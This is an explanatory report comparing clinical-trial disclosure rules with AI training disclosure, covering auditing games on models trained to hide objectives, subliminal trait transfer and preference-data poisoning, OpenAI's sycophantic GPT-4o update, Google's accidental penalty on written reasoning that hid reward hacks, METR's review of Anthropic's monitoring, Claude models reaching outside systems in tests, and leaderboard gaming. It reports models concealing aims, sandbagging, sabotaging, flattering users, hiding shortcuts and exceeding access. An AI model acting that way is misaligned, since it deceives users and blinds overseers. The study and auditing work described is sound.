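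In May 2026 Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, described a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 116 (50%) on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The overall reporting rate of 58% is well below the 83.6% that sponsors had reached under the older rules, which had no fines. The comparison is unfair to the new law, because sponsors had years to catch up on the older trials, and trials that finish early may not be typical. Still, having a fine in the law was not enough to get most of these results reported on time.

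Some sponsors nominally met the requirement by uploading incomplete documents. The study found 47 that omitted the number of participants, results for one or more primary outcomes, or both. In some cases, readers could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors could upload any document as a PDF, and Bruckner concluded that regulators had never checked the contents.

After the study appeared, 20 health groups asked the EMA to act. The agency replied less than three weeks later, on 2 July, with its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). By then it had begun to email sponsors directly and had given national regulators a way to monitor missing results in their own countries. It also promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026.

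These steps repeat what seemed to work for the older trials, except that there is no public ranking. *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, notes that the public still cannot see which sponsors are late and that nobody has taken responsibility for checking what they upload. The United States does check submissions, at a cost of up to $14.5 million a year, and a set of results often needs several rounds of corrections to meet the basic standard.

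## An audit experiment on a model trained with a hidden objective

Experience in medicine can help show how to make AI developers disclose information, but not which facts an auditor would need. Researchers have studied the second question with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people, who do not know what it is, try to find it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

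### How the model acquired its objective

The model's hidden objective was to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, even if people did not want them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and published their version with its training data.

The researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring answers that recommended films, encouraged people to vote or gave numbers with needless decimal places.

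Next they taught the model to exploit the errors. They collected several answers to each prompt, and another model judged how many of the relevant errors each answer exploited. They then used direct preference optimization to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest. (The original team had trained the model to imitate example answers and used reinforcement learning at this stage.) The preference data covered 46 of the errors, and they removed every example to which any of five others applied. The finished model exploited those five more often too, so it had learned a general aim as well as the behaviours in the preference data. An auditor who read only that data would have found no example of the five behaviours, because the model learned them from the documents in the earlier stage.

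The last stage of training taught the model to conceal its objective. One of the 52 supposed errors was that reward models gave very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. The team had a Claude model try to get the target to confess, then trained the target to prefer answers that revealed nothing. Before this stage, when a user asked why an answer included odds as well as a percentage, the model replied that reward models scored such answers higher. Afterwards it replied that it found the format helpful. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew about the objective.

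### What four teams could show

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The game included no model without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

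A comparison of four teams also cannot isolate the effect of what each was given. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that human auditors differ in skill and cannot play the same game twice. The company therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

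Interpretability tools and a search that finds training texts by meaning were key to the agents' successes. The search requires disclosure of the training data, while the interpretability tools require either access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, or a developer willing to run the tools for the auditor.

Interpretability in the original game also depended partly on the data, because Marks and colleagues had trained the human auditors' tool on the synthetic documents. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The 2025 replication used a standard sparse autoencoder, which still contained a feature that became active when the model recommended films or added needless decimals. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor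 who didn't know.

Some methods need neither weights nor data. Marks and colleagues found that the model revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's next message. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, the figure was 11.4%. At that rate, an auditor who took 20 independent samples would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.114)^20 ≈ 91%

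of seeing at least one such answer. Both methods require control over the format of the model's input, which an ordinary chat window does not give. They are also easy to defeat, since neither worked on the rebuilt model after its concealment training.

### Success by access and tool

AuditBench avoids relying on one model by using 56, also based on Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. It then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

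An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated behaviour test | Conversation | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Control of input format | 58.0% |
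| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Control of input format | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor began, with a helper model | Control of input format | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools needed control of the input format and a helper model that wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results, but they did not need the weights. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

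One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When an agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote some from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. This worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. Reading the training conversations would probably have exposed the same pattern.

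Tools that examined the weights gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Agents sometimes followed false leads from a noisy tool when it would have been better to keep asking questions. So access to weights can help an auditor who knows how to use it, but does not guarantee a better audit.

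The model's training affected the agents' success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which learned from documents and had weaker concealment training. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. On that type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Commercial fine-tuning relies heavily on example answers, so the hardest type may better indicate how audits of commercial models would go.

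This difference affects how much reassurance a clean audit gives. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model still has a hidden behaviour is about 33% if audits catch 51.3% of cases, and about 44% if they catch 22.2%. An auditor who does not know how the developer trained the model cannot tell which figure is closer to the true chance.

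AuditBench did not give its agents the training data, so it cannot show how much disclosing it would have helped. The evidence on whether access to training data helps auditing comes mainly from Anthropic's agents and one model. The planted behaviours are also narrow, and flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

Other auditing games suggest that results depend heavily on how much the model's output reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted racial, gender and age biases in models that answered clinical questions. Without interpretability tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated the bias in its written reasoning. An auditor who sees only final answers would not have that evidence.

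Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work but not to hide the sabotage. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about models that deliberately underperform, in which auditors did much worse. They classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models themselves.

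### Traits that do not show in the data

An auditor who reads all the training data can still miss the source of a flaw, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal learning* (2025). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Language models that inspected the lists could not identify the animal.

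Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that a model's probabilities are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student that learns to favour those numbers would then come to favour owls too. This would help explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Students have also picked up traits from a teacher's computer code, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the effect in models that process images.

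The effect also depends on the training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that it comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of change it allows. Nief and colleagues found the strongest effect at middling ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

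Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. The same data can therefore be almost harmless in one training run and not in another, and an auditor who has the data but not the settings cannot tell which to expect.

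Nief and colleagues also found that a student model showed a preference learned from its teacher much more often when tested with the system prompt (a standard opening instruction) used in training. They trained the student on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. At one rank, the student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers with the instruction and 13% without it, not far above the untrained model's 9%. An auditor who did not know the instruction could easily have missed the preference.

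### Hidden traits in real preference data

Preference data can carry a hidden trait even if nobody has invented or altered a single comparison. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a method called logit-linear selection, which picks comparisons out of an existing dataset. Let A be the preferred answer, B the rejected one and s a secret instruction, such as an order to agree with the user whatever the facts. A model gives each comparison the score

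w = [log P(A with s) − log P(B with s)] − [log P(A) − log P(B)]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. If A is normally twice as probable as B, but four times as probable under the secret instruction, the score is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. A high score means that the instruction makes the model lean further towards the answer that the raters had already preferred.

Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 high-scoring comparisons from 740,000, using one instruction to be sycophantic and another to be malicious. They trained five models on each selection. The intended trait grew stronger in all five, including four unrelated to the model that made the selection. Such comparisons look unrelated to the instruction, so an auditor would need to know how the developer chose them and what it left out.

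A setting that seems cautious can make this worse. Direct preference optimization penalizes the model for departing from its starting point, and the weight on that penalty, β, is supposed to limit unwanted change. Feng and colleagues used the same selection method to pass on a love of owls. On one dataset, students barely acquired the preference when β was 0.02, and it became stronger when the team raised β from 0.04 to 0.16.

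An auditor who has the starting model as well as the training data can find hidden traits that reading the data may not reveal. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that makes the training data most probable, which in theory is the one that produced them. It first finds a set of numbers that acts on the model like an instruction, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number lists from teacher models that favored one of four animals, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions after seeing examples never named the right one. For almost all the models trained on selected comparisons, at least one of three SALVE runs produced wording that clearly pointed to the trait.

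SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it. Most experiments have also used simple traits such as a favourite animal, and nobody yet knows which complex behaviours can spread this way. Even so, if a developer disclosed only its data, an auditor could not run the check, which also requires the starting model. Knowing which model wrote or selected the data, under what instructions, and whether it shares an origin with the model in training would help the auditor judge the risk before testing.

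## Three training disclosures that developers made voluntarily

Unlike the organisers of an auditing game, people outside a company do not know which flaws a commercial model has, and they learn much of what they know about training faults from the developers. California and the European Union now require some disclosures, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the details below by choice.

### OpenAI's flattering update

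On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

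OpenAI published its first explanation of GPT‑4o's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". He was delighted with the much longer one that followed on 2 May, and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

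The longer account explains how OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

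An invented example shows how this can happen without a fault in any single signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's lead is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The frank answer leads by 0.4 points at a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points at a weight of 0.4, so training then pushes the model towards flattery. An auditor who knew the signals but not their weights could not tell which way training would push the model. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

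OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, and the company suspects that the combination caused the problem.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions, with good results, and then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the second test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between two answers and how much they used the product, so it partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well on it.

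OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Managers weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

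While the update was live, anyone with access to ChatGPT could check that the model flattered people. OpenAI's explanation for the flattery could not be checked by outsiders, because it depends on reward weights, test results and testers' comments that the company has not released. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information.

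A fine-tuning record filed before 24 April could have listed the new feedback signal and its weight, the tests OpenAI had run and the testers' doubts. An auditor might then have asked why a model newly trained on users' approval had not been tested for flattery. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, and the record would have helped only if someone had read it before the release. Because the flattery was so obvious, catching it before release would have gained a few days. The benefit could be much larger for a change that users do not notice, such as a slight bias in medical or financial advice.

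OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good, and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates. The new release notes are public, but outsiders can't see whether managers have overruled testers again.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

On 13 October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Users could not have noticed the fault, because it arose in a small training run that was not part of any product.

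Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. Developers penalize shortcuts during training and also read the reasoning to detect them. If the penalty also depends on the reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

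Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the model became much less open about shortcuts during the training run, with hacking-related terms becoming 61% less frequent. But features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong.

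An auditor given only the 61% figure could not have interpreted the fall in mentions without knowing which text the penalty covered. If it covered only final answers, training would have given the model no direct reason to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so fewer mentions would probably have meant fewer shortcuts. But a penalty that also covered the reasoning would have reduced mentions whether or not the model cheated less.

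A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become, if we assume that the run began with 100 shortcuts and that their number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

A monitor that caught all the shortcuts the model mentioned, and no others, would have recorded a 10% fall in shortcuts while the true number rose by 26%. The number of shortcuts it missed would have quadrupled. Mentions of hacking fell much more in Google's word count than in this calculation. The model may have written less about the shortcuts it did mention, or the 26% figure may be a poor estimate of the rise in shortcuts.

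Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though only two runs were compared and other differences between them could have contributed.

Even a penalty applied only to final answers can make a model's reasoning less revealing. In small artificial tasks, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalized models for mentioning in their output that they had completed a task by a certain kind of cheating. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although the penalty applied only to the output. So an auditor who knows that a penalty covered only answers has better grounds for trusting the reasoning,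 but still needs to check the model's solutions.

Only Google can check its figures, because nobody outside the company has the model or the records of the run. Outside testers examined Gemini 4 Argon for risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but testing a finished product cannot reveal what happened in a separate experiment. The figures also don't show how often any released Gemini model hides its shortcuts.

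Registering a plan before training helps to reveal deliberate departures from it, but it might not have exposed this accident. Google did not mean the penalty to cover the reasoning, so the plan would have contained the same mistake. To catch it, an auditor would have needed information from the run itself, such as a sample of the exact text that determined the penalty.

Records from past runs could also help when researchers invent new tests. Cheng points out that on a test called CoTControl, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. There is no evidence that a misapplied penalty explains the result, but an auditor who had a record of what the model's training penalized could now investigate.

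### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to training pressure in about 8% of training episodes. The group described this as at least the second independent incident of its type and argued that such failures would be dangerous in more powerful systems.

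Anthropic discussed several of its errors in its *Risk Report*, a long public document published in August 2026. In his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists sections on grading pressure on reasoning, direct training on bad behaviour during a production run, and AI agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. He gives the company credit for disclosing things it did not have to, provided that it was not leaving out the worst.

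The report assesses the danger from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, including an internal model that the public could not use. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most lesser kinds from causing a catastrophe. Those safeguards include automated monitoring of how its own staff and systems use the models. But Anthropic removed some material from the public version, so its readers could not weigh all the evidence.

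Reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, read the internal version and published their conclusions on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm as low, but their main reason differed from Anthropic's. They thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and put less trust in the safeguards or the alignment training.

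The reason the risk is low matters for the next model. Good monitoring may also keep a more capable model safe, but limited ability is less reassuring with each gain in ability. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to judge its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and could not have discovered the error. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. A confidential filing could address that concern, because the auditor would read everything and publish only a judgment.

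Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report, not the raw records behind it, so they could not tell whether the report left anything out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they made only minor changes after Anthropic commented and altered none of their conclusions.

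METR had much more access for a companion review of the risks from AI that automates research, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information. Readers of the review therefore know about any important gap, even if they cannot see the redacted information.

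An earlier exchange shows how such a review can change a developer's account. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support one of the report's conclusions. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR issued an updated review. METR kept the original review public and explained the differences in an appendix, so readers can follow the change as they can in a trial registry.

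In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against accepting METR as an auditor because it has too few staff, is not truly independent and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify METR.

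The point about authority is correct, at least for the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. The criticisms in METR's reviews suggest that its ties have not made it timid. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public might never learn of a damning review that a developer had vetoed.

The misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. By then the company had been relying on its monitoring for months. If it had filed the withheld examples with an outside auditor at the start, the auditor could have reached the same judgment while Anthropic was still deciding how widely to use the models. Most of the facts in dispute concern monitoring, so a record limited to training data and reward signals would have omitted them.

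### Faults that nobody publishes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deserve credit for these disclosures. Outsiders could hardly have discovered Google's accident or the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI could have offered no explanation beyond its short post of 29 April. Publishing also gives critics material they would otherwise lack, while a company that made the same mistakes and said nothing avoids that criticism and may even look more careful.

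For this reason, the three cases cannot show how common such faults are. If developers published half of all serious training faults, three published cases would imply about six in total. If they published one in 20, the total would be about 60. Nobody can tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has a list of all training runs to compare the cases with. In medicine, researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because companies had to submit all their trials to the FDA.

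The published cases are probably not typical either. OpenAI had to give some explanation because users had already seen the fault, while Google and Anthropic chose to describe problems that outsiders could not see. Developers are least likely to disclose faults that are both invisible and embarrassing. Few companies have so far had outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the four participants in its pilot study of risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

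Even a developer that wants to disclose everything may not know what it has missed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have gone online.

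The search had accidentally missed a set of transcripts, so the first announcement was incomplete. Staff discovered this in August because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. That review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

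## Private model variants on a public leaderboard

AI developers can publish only the test scores that suit them, much as trial sponsors have done with trial outcomes. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, because outsiders could find models there whose scores never appeared in public. University researchers launched the site in May 2023. It was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

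### How Arena turns votes into scores

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would penalize models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that links raters' choices to a reward model's scores. It finds the strength of each model, β, that makes all the votes together most probable, and converts it to a score:

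score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes for each one it loses. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a 50-point lead to 57%. Many models have similar scores, so a few points can move a model several places.

The scores also contain random error, because a different set of voters and prompts would have given slightly different scores. For evenly matched models, the standard error (the typical size of this error) is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

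### Models under codenames

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. It gives the developer the results privately and puts a score on the leaderboard only if the developer releases the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private tests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models less often than its rivals.

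Between January and March 2025, the team used a script to collect 5,864 pairings from the site and asked the models to identify themselves. They used the answers to trace 64 private models on the main leaderboard to ten organisations. They attributed 10 of these to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. A separate search of Arena's image leaderboard found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43.

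A model's output about its own identity is imperfect evidence of who developed it. One of LMArena's own experimental models, for instance, produced a response identifying it as ChatGPT. The study also coincided with the preparations for Llama 4, so Meta's lead over other developers in the number of private models tested may have been temporary. More importantly, Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by testing so many.

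"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the possible gain in two other ways. In a simulation, a developer that tested 20 variants of differing quality and kept the best gained about 50 points. In a test on the real site, two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

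LMArena correctly objected that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise, because it can publish the higher score.

### The best of 27

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average about two standard errors above the true level:

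expected excess ≈ 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 13 points (after 3,000 votes each)

The excess depends on the number of variants and on how many votes each one receives.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

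Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N), which gives 2.57 standard errors for 27 variants. That is an upper bound, so it overstates the expected gain.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes an earlier claim that private testing could add 100 points or more, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. The published paper's main text gives a lower figure of 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still mentions 100 points for 10 variants.

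Most of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a distortion. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes random error with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the winner's score will be about 42 points above the variants' average true score. About 38 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 4 come from random error.

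LMArena is right that those 38 points are not an error. But a rival that submits only one model cannot gain them, so a developer with a slightly weaker set of models can still rank higher. The advantage may also be limited to Arena, whose users pose many puzzles and programming questions.

LMArena also argues that the part due to luck disappears as people vote on the released model. That takes time if the earlier votes still count. An excess of 13 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 8 after 2,000 more votes and to about 1 after 27,000 more. Developers tend to advertise their scores at launch, when the excess is largest.

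To interpret a score, readers need to know how many variants the developer tried. Suppose two models each score 1,300 after 3,000 votes. If one was the only version and the other was the best of 27 equally good ones, the second model's true level is probably closer to 1,287. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone, just as they can't tell from a trial's one significant outcome whether the researchers measured one outcome or ten.

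A fine-tuning disclosure should include the number of variants, since variants often differ only in how the developer fine-tuned them. Choosing the variant that voters like best also shapes the final model, much as another round of preference training would. The count should include variants that the developer tested only in-house, because a developer could compare dozens of variants on ArenaHard and send only the winner to Arena. ArenaHard is a public set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge, and its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

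### Unequal access to voters' prompts

Private testing also supplies data for further training. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may get only a sample. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

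LMArena complained that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The figures differ largely because the definitions of "open" differ. The published paper gives 8.9% for models with fully open-source licences, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data help by fine-tuning a small model three times with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the ArenaHard prompts. The version trained on 70% Arena data beat it on 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

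LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the 112% figure is not evidence of how models would score on the live site. The close correlation between the two rankings suggests that some of the gain would carry over, but the experiment did not measure how much. It also did not show that any company trained its models this way.

### The Llama 4 score

According to Willison's *llama 4*, Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. That score put it in second place, but the version of Maverick that people could download was different.

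LMArena said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version performed worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it.

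According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized versions, and the model's name there included the word "Experimental". However, Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

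Meta advertised the score of one model and released another, whereas a trial sponsor that switches outcomes has still tested the drug it sells. Disclosing the number of private variants would not have revealed this. Readers also needed to know which variant earned the score and how its fine-tuning differed from the released model's.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena denied giving large companies preferential treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit several. LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could do so, which suggests that the old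 wording had not made it clear.

In its first public reply, which Willison quotes, LMArena said its policy stopped developers "from just reporting the highest score they received", because the leaderboard published only the released model's score. Willison rightly objected that a developer can wait for the private results and then release the variant with the highest score.

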